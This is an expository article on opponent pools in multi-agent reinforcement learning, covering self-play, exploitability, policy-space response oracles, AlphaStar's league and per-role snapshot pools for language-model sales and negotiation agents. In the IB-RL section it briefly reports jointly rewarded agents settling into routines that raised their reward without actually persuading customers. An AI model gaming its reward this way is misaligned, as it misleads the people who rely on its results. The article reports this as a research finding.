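# Opponent pools and conflicting training signals in multi-agent reinforcement learning

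## Games, policies and opponent pools

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A common way to train an agent for a competitive game is self-play, in which the agent plays against copies of itself and a learning algorithm adjusts it after each batch of games. Many self-play systems draw each opponent from a set of policies, called an opponent pool, instead of always using the current copy. The make-up of the pool strongly affects what the agent learns.

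The learner is the agent being trained. Its pool can include snapshots, which are frozen earlier copies of the learner; fixed opponents, such as scripted bots, which never change and are not copies of the learner; and exploiters, which are agents trained to beat one particular policy. In cooperative games, the members of the pool are partners. A sampling rule sets the probability that each member is chosen next.

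*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2022) traces self-play back to Arthur Samuel's work on checkers in the 1950s. TD-Gammon later used it to reach expert level at backgammon, and AlphaGo combined it with records of expert moves to beat the world champion at Go. The system that mastered the video game Dota 2 played against past versions of itself as well as the latest one, and the training of the system that mastered StarCraft II also included exploiter agents.

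### Payoffs and policies

A game gives each player a set of actions and a payoff, a number that depends on what all the players do. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. π(a|s) is the probability that policy π takes action a in state s, the situation the player faces.

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs are opposite, so whatever one wins the other loses. In a common-payoff game, the payoffs are identical, as when two people meet in a narrow corridor and either get past each other or both get stuck. In a general-sum game, the payoffs are neither opposite nor identical.

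Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum. The table gives the learner's payoff, and the opponent's is the same number with its sign reversed.

| Learner plays | Opponent: rock | Opponent: paper | Opponent: scissors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

It is also non-transitive, because paper beats rock and scissors beat paper, yet rock beats scissors. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) contrast such games with transitive ones, where beating a policy implies beating everything that policy beats, so all policies can be ranked by strength. Real games have both transitive and non-transitive elements. A chess beginner loses to nearly everyone, but among strong players style can matter as much as rank.

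The prisoner's dilemma is general-sum. Each player either cooperates or defects, and each cell gives the learner's payoff followed by the opponent's.

| Learner plays | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are the customary payoffs. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) rescales several games to match them, with mutual cooperation worth 3. The learner earns more by defecting, whatever the opponent does. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they could have had by cooperating.

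### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

A best response is a policy that earns as much as possible against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the best response is to play paper. Against one that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is still to play paper every time, which earns an average of 0.25 points a game.

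A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium has both players choosing each action a third of the time. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it is mutual defection. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same payoff, called the value of the game, so a learner can aim for any of them. This need not be true in general-sum games. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) points out that two players can each follow a policy from a good equilibrium and both do badly because they picked different equilibria. In the corridor, for example, the players do well if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but not if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

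Exploitability measures how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a policy, compared with equilibrium play. For a two-player zero-sum game, write u(π, o) for the learner's payoff when it plays π against opponent o, and v for the value of the game. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v - \min_{o} u(\pi, o).$$

The minimum corresponds to the opponent that hurts the learner most. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. A policy that always plays rock has exploitability 1, since paper beats it every time. The half-rock policy above has exploitability 0.25, and the even mixture has exploitability 0. When both players have learned policies, researchers usually report the average of their exploitabilities. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses this average, which is zero only when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

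Exploitability needs more care outside zero-sum games, because the opponent's gain there is not necessarily the learner's loss. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a best-responding opponent gets 5 against a player that always cooperates, which is 4 more than in equilibrium, but only the equilibrium payoff of 1 against a player that always defects. Always defecting therefore counts as unexploitable, even though it prevents both players from receiving the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

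Even in zero-sum games, exploitability is a narrow measure of skill. Schmid compares a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. The two have the same exploitability because a perfect opponent beats both. Exploitability is also infeasible to compute exactly in large games, because finding an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree. Researchers therefore often train an exploiter and record how much it wins. This gives a lower bound on the true exploitability, since a better exploiter might win more.

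### The policy-gradient update

Most learners in this field are neural networks, and the standard way to train them is the policy gradient. The learner plays some games with its current policy. For each action it took, the algorithm computes the advantage, the actual result minus a baseline, which is the result expected before the action. The algorithm then changes the network's parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

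With a pool, the quantity being maximised is the learner's average payoff over the opponents it meets. If q(o) is the probability of meeting opponent o and θ stands for the network's parameters, that average is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{o} q(o)\, u(\pi_\theta, o),$$

and its gradient, the direction of steepest improvement, is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_{o} q(o)\; \mathbb{E}_{s,a \,\mid\, \pi_\theta,\, o}\big[ A_o(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \big].$$

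The expectation is over the states and actions that occur when the learner plays against o, summed over the steps of a game. The factor ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in parameters that makes action a more likely in state s. A_o(s,a), the advantage of that action against o, sets the size and sign of the change.

The opponents enter this formula in three places. The sampling rule fixes the weights q(o). Each opponent also steers the game into some states more than others, so the learner gets hardly any practice in the rest. Finally, each opponent changes what an action is worth. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, write the value of an action as a function of both the state and the opponent. Rock-paper-scissors has a single state, so an opponent there can change only the values of the actions. For a learner that currently plays each move with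 equal probability, paper has an advantage of +1 against an opponent that always plays rock and −1 against one that always plays scissors.

To the learner, an opponent with a fixed policy is part of the environment. Zhong and colleagues show that averaging over the opponent's actions gives an ordinary single-agent problem with its own rewards and transition rules. Each fixed opponent in a pool is therefore a separate task, and q(o) is the share of training it receives. The formula contains no term for equilibrium or for robustness to unfamiliar opponents. A learner that maximises J has found a best response to this particular mixture of opponents. If the mixture is half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors, the best response is to play paper every time, which an opponent who notices can beat by playing scissors.

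To choose a pool is thus to choose an objective. The prisoner's dilemma makes the point with friendlier opponents. Suppose a game lasts eight rounds and the pool has two members, one that always defects and one that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. Always cooperating earns 24 points against tit-for-tat and nothing against the defector. Always defecting earns 12 and 8. If those are the learner's only options, cooperation pays better when tit-for-tat makes up more than 40% of its games and defection pays better below that, although nothing about the game itself has changed. (A policy that reacts to the other player's moves can do better than either.)

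### Cycling and forgetting

The simplest pool contains only the latest copy of the learner. It requires no maintenance, and the opponent's strength always matches the learner's. Its weakness appears in matching pennies, a two-action game similar to rock-paper-scissors. Two players each show heads or tails; one wins a point if the coins match, the other if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability one half.

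Suppose the learner is the matching player. Let x be its probability of heads minus one half, and let y be the same quantity for its opponent. The learner's expected payoff is 4xy and the opponent's is −4xy. If each side follows its own gradient against the other's current policy, x changes at rate 4y and y at rate −4x. This movement is always perpendicular to the line from the equilibrium to the current point, so the pair of policies moves in a circle around the equilibrium and doesn't converge to it. The opponent leans towards heads, the learner follows, the opponent switches to tails to escape, the learner follows again, and the cycle repeats. With steps of a finite size, the path spirals outwards.

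Zhong and colleagues observed these orbits in experiments on matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. Larger steps produce a coarser version of the same pattern. *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization* (2025) illustrates the problem with a rock-paper-scissors agent that best-responds to its opponent's previous move. The agent goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, a cycle of period three.

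Policies that keep circling can still succeed by some standards. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, proved that when two players with two actions each follow their gradients in very small steps, their average payoffs converge to those of some Nash equilibrium, even if their policies never settle. But people who train an agent usually want to stop and use the result, and a policy taken from the middle of the loop may be easy to beat. Averaging the policies does not always help either. Schmid constructs a small game where both players see everything, yet repeated best responses alternate forever and both the current and average policies remain highly exploitable.

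When training cycles, the learner gets better against the newest policy but forgets how to beat some older ones. Hernandez and colleagues tested for this by saving copies of a learner throughout training and playing them all against each other. In ten repetitions of rock-paper-scissors, with a memory of the last three rounds, each copy trained by plain self-play beat the one just before it, but results against copies from further back swung between winning and losing. In Connect Four, where skill is much more transitive, the same method improved slowly, with an average win rate of 53% against earlier copies. These results come from single representative runs, but the contrast matches what theory predicts. Forgetting matters most in games where beating the current opponent requires a move that an earlier opponent could exploit.

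The obvious response is to keep snapshots in the pool, so that the learner continues to train against its old opponents. This resembles fictitious play, a method from the early 1950s in which each player best-responds to the average of its opponent's past play. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy then converges to equilibrium, but the latest policy may not, so a pool of snapshots does not guarantee that the learner will stop cycling. The learner also plays some of its games against weak opponents. In a grid-world soccer game, Zhong and colleagues found that learners facing a random past copy improved more slowly than those facing the latest copy, the best past copy or a rival trained alongside them.

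The need for opponent pools in zero-sum games is now less clear than it once seemed. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared learning algorithms over more than 7,000 training runs, measuring exact exploitability in five large games. The more elaborate methods, including those built on fictitious play and those that grow a population of best responses, did not outperform generic policy-gradient methods such as PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Some newer solvers damp the circling by regularisation, which pulls the policy towards a reference policy. *Data-Augmented Game Starts* builds on two of these solvers. One pulls towards uniform play, and the other pulls towards a moving average of the learner's own parameters, so past learning influences training without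 any old opponents being kept.

So matching pennies is a good argument against naive self-play but a weaker one for opponent pools. But Rudolph and colleagues tested adversarial games, where low exploitability is a sensible goal. General-sum and common-payoff games may have several equilibria, some much better than others, and the choice of opponents or partners can decide which one the learner reaches.

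### From board games to language models

Researchers now apply the same methods to language models. The state is a written description of the game so far, the action is the move the model writes, and log π(a|s) is the log-probability of that text. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trains models of 4 and 8 billion parameters by self-play on a trading negotiation and on a word game in which each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. An earlier system, MARSHAL, used tic-tac-toe, three-card Kuhn poker, and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, according to *One Model, All Roles* (2026). Arumugam and colleagues train two small models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, auctions, two negotiation games and Kuhn poker. They use pools of scripted strategies, and the learner's reward includes its payoff and penalties for being exploited and for colluding.

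## How opponents enter a pool and how they are drawn

Anyone building an opponent pool must decide which policies to include and how often the learner plays each one. The sampling rule matters as much as the membership, because an opponent the learner almost never plays contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

### Where opponents come from

The simplest opponent is the learner's current copy. In a symmetric game, one network can play every seat and learn from all of them. This risks overfitting to a single rival, as well as cycling and forgetting. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) measured a form of this overfitting in laser tag, a grid-world game where players score by hitting each other with a beam. Pairs of agents, each with its own network, were trained in several runs that differed only in random seed,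 and then agents from different runs were paired with each other. On a small map, two agents from the same run scored 30.44 points between them, but agents from different runs scored only 20.03, a loss of 34%. On the largest map the loss was 72%. In an apple-gathering game, where players have little reason to react to each other, the loss was under 1%.

Training against saved snapshots of the learner is the usual guard against forgetting. AlphaGo's developers added a snapshot to the pool every 500 training iterations and drew one as the opponent for each small batch of games, according to *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* (Qin, Pang and Yu, 2019). Snapshots also give the learner a fixed opponent, unlike its current copy, which changes with every update.

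Snapshots all descend from the same learner, so the pool lacks any strategy that learner never tried. A pool also doesn't guarantee that a neural network will retain what it has learned. Qin and colleagues point out that each update can change all of the network's weights, so training against a new opponent can worsen its replies to an old one. Covering a wide pool well enough to prevent this takes many games.

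Fixed opponents bring in behaviour from outside the learner's history. A scripted bot takes little compute to run, and because it never changes, a rising win rate against it means that the learner has improved at beating that bot, though it may have learned little else. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) showed this with language models playing Deal-or-No-Deal, a negotiation over books, hats and balls in which each player has private values and both get nothing if they fail to agree. One 9-billion-parameter model, trained against a fixed copy of the model it had started from, reached agreement in 89.7% of games with that opponent, but in only 59.6% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had not met in training, and 56.3% with a copy of itself.

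Exploiters supply attacks that the learner's own snapshots lack. An exploiter trains against its target until it wins reliably, then joins the pool, where the target has to learn a defence. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, relied on exploiters to train AlphaStar, the first system to reach StarCraft II's top human league. Each exploiter needs its own training run, which takes a lot of compute. If the target is far stronger, the exploiter loses nearly every game and gets little signal about how to improve. Many exploiters also have only one surprise attack, which is easy to beat for an opponent that expects it.

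### Best responses added in rounds

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method that Lanctot and colleagues proposed, is a more systematic way to fill a pool. An oracle here is a procedure that returns a best response, at least approximately. In practice it is a run of reinforcement learning. Each round goes as follows:

1. Play the policies in each player's pool against those in the other's, and record the average payoffs in a table.
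2. Treat the table as a small game in which each action is the choice of a policy, and compute a probability for every policy.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new policy to the pool and start again.

The self-play survey by Zhang and colleagues gives an example in rock-paper-scissors, using the equilibrium of the small game in step 2. The pool starts with only rock. The best response is paper, so paper joins the pool. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so the next policy trains against paper alone and learns scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium gives each a probability of one third, and no new policy can earn more than zero against that mixture.

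Several older methods differ from this one only in how step 2 assigns probabilities to policies. Putting all the probability on the newest policy gives repeated best response, which cycles. Equal probabilities give fictitious play. The equilibrium rule gives double oracle, an algorithm for two-player games small enough that exact best responses can be computed. Lanctot and colleagues add a minimum probability for every policy, because a learner that meets only equilibrium opponents gets no practice in situations those opponents avoid. In laser tag, a parallel version of PSRO cut the loss from switching opponents to 5.5% on the small map and 15% on the largest.

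Exploitability can rise during PSRO before it falls. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game of three strategies, A, B and C. B beats A by 1 point, C beats B by 2, and A ties with C. A pool that contains only A has exploitability 1. After one round the pool contains A and B, and the equilibrium between those two is to play B every time. C beats B by 2, so exploitability rises to 2. Playing A two thirds of the time and B one third would have reduced it to 2/3. Step 2 does not produce this mixture because the table has no entry for C.

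In a large game, researchers usually have to stop PSRO long before it converges, and the mixture may then be more exploitable than it was in an earlier round. McAleer and colleagues propose a variant, anytime PSRO, that looks for the least exploitable mixture of the existing pool by training an unrestricted opponent against it. With exact calculations, exploitability never rises from one round to the next. Convergence can still be slow. In a larger version of rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium mixes all the strategies, a method that adds one deterministic policy at a time must add them all. Another variant, self-play PSRO, also adds a policy that randomises, and it converged in only a few rounds in many of their test games.

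The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Each new policy may have to learn the basics of the game from scratch, and the payoff table grows quickly with the number of players. With 50 policies per player, it has 2,500 entries for two players and 6.25 million for four. Even in a six-card poker game, Lanctot and colleagues found that PSRO improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while a neural-network version of fictitious play ended up less exploitable than PSRO. PSRO earned more against weak fixed bots, perhaps because its policies had trained to exploit particular mistakes. Rudolph and colleagues found that well-tuned policy-gradient methods can match this whole family of methods in some zero-sum games.

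### Sampling rules

Suppose the pool holds K snapshots, numbered from 1 (oldest) to K (newest). The simplest rule is to always draw snapshot K, but this does nothing to prevent forgetting.

Uniform sampling draws each of the pool's K snapshots with probability 1/K. It is closely related to fictitious play, which Brown published in 1951, because drawing a random snapshot and keeping it for a whole game amounts to playing against the average of the opponent's past policies. The two would be identical if the learner trained to a full best response before each new snapshot. Most developers instead save snapshots on a schedule, whether or not the learner has finished adapting, so the convergence proof for fictitious play does not directly apply.

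Uniform sampling is also slow to shift training toward newer opponents. In the rock-paper-scissors example, once the pool holds rock and paper, the best response to an even mixture of the two is paper again, whereas the equilibrium rule leads to scissors. Old opponents also accumulate far more games than new ones. If training lasts 100 rounds and the pool gains a snapshot at the start of each, the first snapshot gets about 5.2 rounds' worth of games (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100), while the fiftieth gets about 0.7.

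Recency-weighted rules lean the other way. One version draws uniformly from a window of recent snapshots and ignores the rest. Another makes the probability proportional to the snapshot's number, so with ten snapshots the newest gets 18% of the games and the oldest 2%. A third gives the newest a fixed share p and divides the remainder equally:

$$q(K) = p, \qquad q(k) = \frac{1-p}{K-1} \quad \text{for } k < K.$$

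All these rules depend only on a snapshot's age, which is a poor guide to how much the learner can still gain from it. Prioritised fictitious self-play, which Vinyals and colleagues introduced for AlphaStar, uses results instead. If x_o is the learner's estimated win rate against opponent o, then

$$q(o) = \frac{f(x_o)}{\sum_{c} f(x_c)},$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates c and f is a weighting function. They used two. The function x(1 − x) favours evenly matched opponents, and (1 − x)^m favours hard ones, more strongly as m increases.

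Take a pool of three opponents that the learner beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With x(1 − x), the weights are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, which add up to 0.50. With (1 − x)², they are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each weight by its total gives the share of games:

| Learner's win rate | Uniform | x(1 − x) | (1 − x)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 33% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 28% |
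| 0.2 | 33% | 32% | 71% |

The difference is greatest when the pool contains one dangerous opponent among many weak ones. If the learner beats 99 snapshots 95% of the time and one exploiter 10% of the time, uniform sampling gives the exploiter 1% of the games, and a learner that ignored it would still have a high average win rate. The exploiter gets about 2% of the games under x(1 − x) and 77% under the hard-opponent rule, (1 − x)². Vinyals and colleagues describe the hard-opponent rule as an approximation to maximising the learner's worst result against the pool, whereas uniform sampling maximises its average result.

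The hard-opponent rule can waste games, because a learner that loses almost every time gets little information about which of its moves were good. Weighting opponents by x(1 − x), where x is the learner's probability of winning, favors those against whom the outcome is most uncertain, because x(1 − x) is the variance of a game that ends in a win or a loss. Vinyals and colleagues used this weighting for exploiters and for main agents that were struggling. Both rules need up-to-date estimates of the win rates. Neither gives any games to an opponent that the learner always beats, so AlphaStar's training system had to keep testing its agents against old opponents to notice when an agent had forgotten how to beat one.

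Experiments with language models also support using evenly matched opponents. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model play six games, including Connect Four and Kuhn poker, against a random player, a copy of itself, and a tree-search program that simulated between 5 and 1,000 continuations. The model won 57% of its games against the random player, about half against its copy, and between 35% and 5% against the search program, depending on the program's strength. Their method, called SCO-PAL, then labelled each move good or bad according to how often it led to a win, and fine-tuned the model on the results.

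Games against a copy of the model produced the most even balance of good and bad moves, and the model trained on them had the best average win rate against four test opponents. Games against very strong or very weak opponents had fewer distinct moves because one side kept winning in the same way. Repeating examples from games against the weakest search program to match the amount of self-play data made the results worse. The model played its games before fine-tuning, so the experiment shows the value of a well-matched opponent but doesn't test one that changes as the learner improves.

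### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar's 2019 training run for the game StarCraft II combined most of these ideas. Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents at once over 44 days, starting each one by having it imitate human games. They regularly added snapshots of the agents to a shared pool, called the league, which grew to almost 900 members.

| Agent type | Number | Opponents | Reset to the imitation policy |
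| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents; 50% the whole league, prioritised; 15% past main exploiters and main-agent snapshots it can no longer beat | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their snapshots if it is losing too often | After every snapshot |
| League exploiter | 6 | The whole league, prioritised | 25% chance after each snapshot |

The main agents were the ones meant to play against people. When a main agent had no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to face, it played that 15% of its games against current main agents instead. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents. A new main exploiter usually had no chance of winning, so when its win rate was below 20%, it played half its games against older main-agent snapshots, chosen with the x(1 − x) rule. It joined the league when it beat all three main agents in more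 than 70% of games or reached its time limit, and then started over from the imitation policy. Vinyals and colleagues reset exploiters to encourage variety. League exploiters searched for strategies that no agent in the league could beat, and joined under similar conditions.

Smaller experiments, with one map and one race, tested the parts separately. Each learner received an Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, from games against a set of test agents. The measure of forgetting was the learner's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

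| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole history, uniform | 1,143 | 69% |
| Whole history, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current copy only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current copy, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play against the current copy produced a strong agent that forgot a lot. Training only against past copies produced agents that forgot less but were much weaker. Mixing the two kept nearly all of both advantages. Prioritising opponents instead of sampling them uniformly raised the rating by 130 points. Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The combined gain of 284 points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 84% against the agent trained without exploiters.

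AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. The league was not the only reason, since a version without any human data had a rating of only 149. AlphaStar also played its human matches on anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it and look for weaknesses that its exploiters had missed.

### Stable targets and stale opponents

Few projects have the resources to train twelve agents, so most use snapshots of one learner. Hugging Face's *Self-Play*, a course page on Unity's ML-Agents toolkit, lists the settings they have to choose: the number of training steps between snapshots, the number of snapshots to keep, how often to change opponents, and the share of games against the current copy. Training is more stable when the opponents change slowly and vary little, but the learner may overfit to them.

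The number of snapshots and the interval between them together determine how far back a pool reaches. Ten snapshots saved 20,000 steps apart reach back 200,000 steps and may all play alike. Ten saved 100,000 steps apart reach back a million steps and cover a wider range of skill, but more of them are likely to be too weak.

In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots to wrestle, fence, box and play air hockey, saving a snapshot every 2,000 updates over a run of 70,000. The newest snapshot is the opponent in 60% to 80% of games, and the older ones share the rest equally. To save memory, they divide 4,096 simultaneous matches into ten groups, give each group one opponent, and redraw the opponents every 200 updates. With a 70% share for the newest snapshot, about three groups face an older one. By the end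 of the run, when the pool holds some 35 snapshots, each older one is drawn on average a little less than once every 2,000 updates. The final policies won or drew more than half their games against every earlier version tested.

How much history is useful depends on how long training lasts. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents for a four-player card game in which the first to empty their hand wins. Each run lasted 320,000 games, few enough to run on a laptop. The table shows how often PPO-trained agents won against three copies of a scripted bot, where an equal share of the wins would be 25%.

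| Opponents in training | Random bot | Greedy bot | Smart bot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current copy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Snapshots | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart bot only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The current copy did best in every column. Patwa suggests that games against snapshots spend part of a small budget on mistakes that the learner can already punish. Each figure comes from a single training run and 1,000 test games, and the sampling error on a difference between two figures is about 2.2 percentage points, so a lead of 2.9 points over snapshots could be chance. A second learning algorithm gave the same order. Against the smart bot, the current copy scored 32.5% and snapshots 28.8%.

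The last row is more surprising, because the agent that trained only against the smart bot was the worst at beating it. With enough training, that agent should have learned a best response. Patwa's explanation is that play against a deterministic opponent keeps leading to the same situations, so the learner explores too little. It may also matter that in self-play the current policy occupied all four seats and learned from each, while against the bot it had only one seat and so got perhaps a quarter as many training examples from the same number of games.

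A longer experiment favoured using more of the older snapshots. *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) trained agents to play rallies of simulated badminton. For the first 3 million steps, the learners faced opponents drawn from a pool of six snapshots, with a strong bias towards the newest. Training then split into two branches. One kept this rule, and the other switched to a broader pool in which 70% of opponents were older snapshots sampled with linear recency weighting, 15% were recent snapshots, 5% were the very newest, and 10% were scripted players. Across five random seeds, the first branch stopped improving at around 3 million steps, while the second kept improving until 5 or 6 million.

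The switch also doubled the share of scripted players, so recency weighting may not explain the whole gain. The test opponents were frozen snapshots, so they resembled those in the broader pool. Still, the badminton and Big 2 results are compatible. Early on, a learner can gain a lot from opponents near its own level, and variety becomes more useful once it has adapted to them. Patwa expects that snapshots might help in longer runs but did not test this. A project with a modest budget can reasonably start by giving most games to the newest opponents and a minority to older ones, then increase that minority if progress stalls.

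### A pool for each role

The two sides in a negotiation or a sales call have different jobs, so a copy of the learner may not be a useful opponent. Wang and colleagues train a sales agent alongside a second model that plays the customer. The sales agent asks for permission to contact the customer again on the messaging app WeChat, and its reward depends mainly on the outcome of the call. The customer model is rewarded for behaving realistically.

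Isolated bilateral reinforcement learning (IB-RL) keeps a separate pool of snapshots for each role. In 70% of iterations, each agent faces the other's current policy. In 20%, the first agent faces a snapshot of the second, and in 10%, the second faces a snapshot of the first.

A dialogue contains text from both roles, so the training code updates each role only on the tokens, or pieces of text, that its own current policy generated. A snapshot's words are part of the context the learner responds to, but they get no gradient. Otherwise, a successful call would make the sales agent's network more likely to produce the customer's lines. Each role also has its own baseline, which is its average reward across its attempts at the same scenario.

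In the sales test, GPT-5.5 played 500 customers, and each agent called every customer three times. The 9-billion-parameter IB-RL agent succeeded at least once with 89.6% of customers, compared with 84.6% for the best agent of that size trained against a fixed customer. In Deal-or-No-Deal, the two IB-RL negotiators reached agreement with GLM-5.2, a model they had not met in training, in 94.8% and 92.9% of games, compared with 88.4% for the best model trained against a fixed opponent. The pair still had habits of their own after training together, agreeing with each other in 97.4% of games but each with a copy of itself in only about 71%.

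When the two sales roles shared one reward, success fell to 38.0%, because the agents settled into routines that raised the reward without persuading real customers any better. With separate rewards but a joint baseline, success was 78.8%. The effect of the snapshots is harder to judge, because the run without them also removed the rule that the customer model updates only half as often as the sales agent, and the researchers did not test the two safeguards separately. In that run, the sales agent's reward collapsed after about 25 iterations and its calls turned into repetitive templates.

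Wang and colleagues also tried a pool of three fixed customers, played by DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, with one drawn at random for each prompt. The resulting sales agent succeeded with only 64.2% of the test customers, while an agent trained against just one small customer model reached 78.8%. They suspect that the gradients from two of the customers interfered with the strategy that worked on the third. Their evidence is that the agent earned an average reward of 0.41 per call from DeepSeek and about 0.33 from each of the others. That gap could also mean that DeepSeek was easier to persuade. Researchers would have to compare the gradients to tell whether the customers were pulling the policy in different directions.

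## When different opponents push a policy in opposite directions

Researchers can check whether two opponents pull a policy in different directions by computing a separate gradient for each and comparing them. Let g_A be the gradient of the learner's payoff against opponent A, and g_B the gradient of its payoff against opponent B. If the learner takes a small step of size η along g_A, its payoff against B changes by about η(g_A · g_B). The two updates conflict when this inner product is negative, because a step that raises the payoff against A then lowers the payoff against B.

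The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

$$\cos(g_A, g_B) = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|}.$$

The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite, whatever their lengths. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), which studies networks that learn several tasks at once, calls two gradients conflicting when this cosine is negative. The same definition applies to an opponent pool because each fixed opponent is a separate task.

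### Games decided by a skill rating

In some games, updates from different opponents never conflict. Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *Pick Your Battles*, consider games whose outcome depends only on the difference between two skill ratings. Write v for the learner's parameters, w for the opponent's, and f for the function that gives each agent its rating. The learner's payoff is then

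$$\phi(v, w) = \sigma\big(f(v) - f(w)\big),$$

where σ is an increasing function. The Elo system has this form, with σ an S-shaped curve that turns a rating difference into a probability of winning.

The proof that gradients cannot conflict takes one line. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_v\, \phi(v, w) = \sigma'\big(f(v) - f(w)\big)\, \nabla f(v).$$

The opponent affects the gradient only through the factor σ′, which is never negative. The inner product of the gradients against any two opponents is therefore ‖∇f(v)‖² times two non-negative numbers, so it is never negative. If both gradients are nonzero, their cosine is exactly 1.

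The choice of opponent still affects the speed of learning. Under Elo, σ′ is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the learner's probability of winning. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 against an equal opponent and about 0.01 against one that the learner beats 99% of the time, so the gradient is about 25 times longer against the equal opponent. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that training against a much weaker opponent gives almost no learning signal. The same is true of a much stronger opponent. AlphaStar's x(1 − x) sampling rule also favours evenly matched opponents.

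The result applies to exact gradients, very small steps and opponents that stay fixed during the update. Its most demanding assumption is that a single number captures everything about an agent that affects its results. A game can violate this even if it has no cycles. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 in 55% of games each, and player 2 beats player 3 in 95%. The players have a clear order, but no set of Elo ratings fits these results. In a round robin, Elo ranks player 2 first because player 2 averages 1.40 points from one game against each opponent, while player 1 averages 1.10. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, use games of this kind to show that a single rating can fail to rank players correctly.

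Their alternative gives each player a strength s and a consistency c:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(c_i\, c_j\, (s_i - s_j)\big).$$

If every player's consistency c is positive, the stronger player is always the favourite. Higher consistency makes a player win more often against weaker opponents and lose more often against stronger ones, which is enough to produce conflicting updates. Suppose a learner with strength 0 and consistency 1 can adjust both numbers directly, and faces one opponent of strength −2 and another of strength +2, each with consistency 1. Its gradients against the two opponents, written as (strength, consistency), point along (1, 2) and (1, −2), and their cosine is −0.6. More strength helps against both opponents, but more consistency helps only against the weaker one. Against the stronger one, the learner gains from taking risks that it should avoid when it is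 the favourite.

Some real games follow a single rating more closely than others. Bertrand and colleagues fitted their model to 4.7 million chess games and 1.7 million StarCraft II games between people. When they used only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the fitted game was fully transitive. StarCraft II looked less transitive even with a threshold of 200 meetings. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations of transitivity in human chess and among Go programs.

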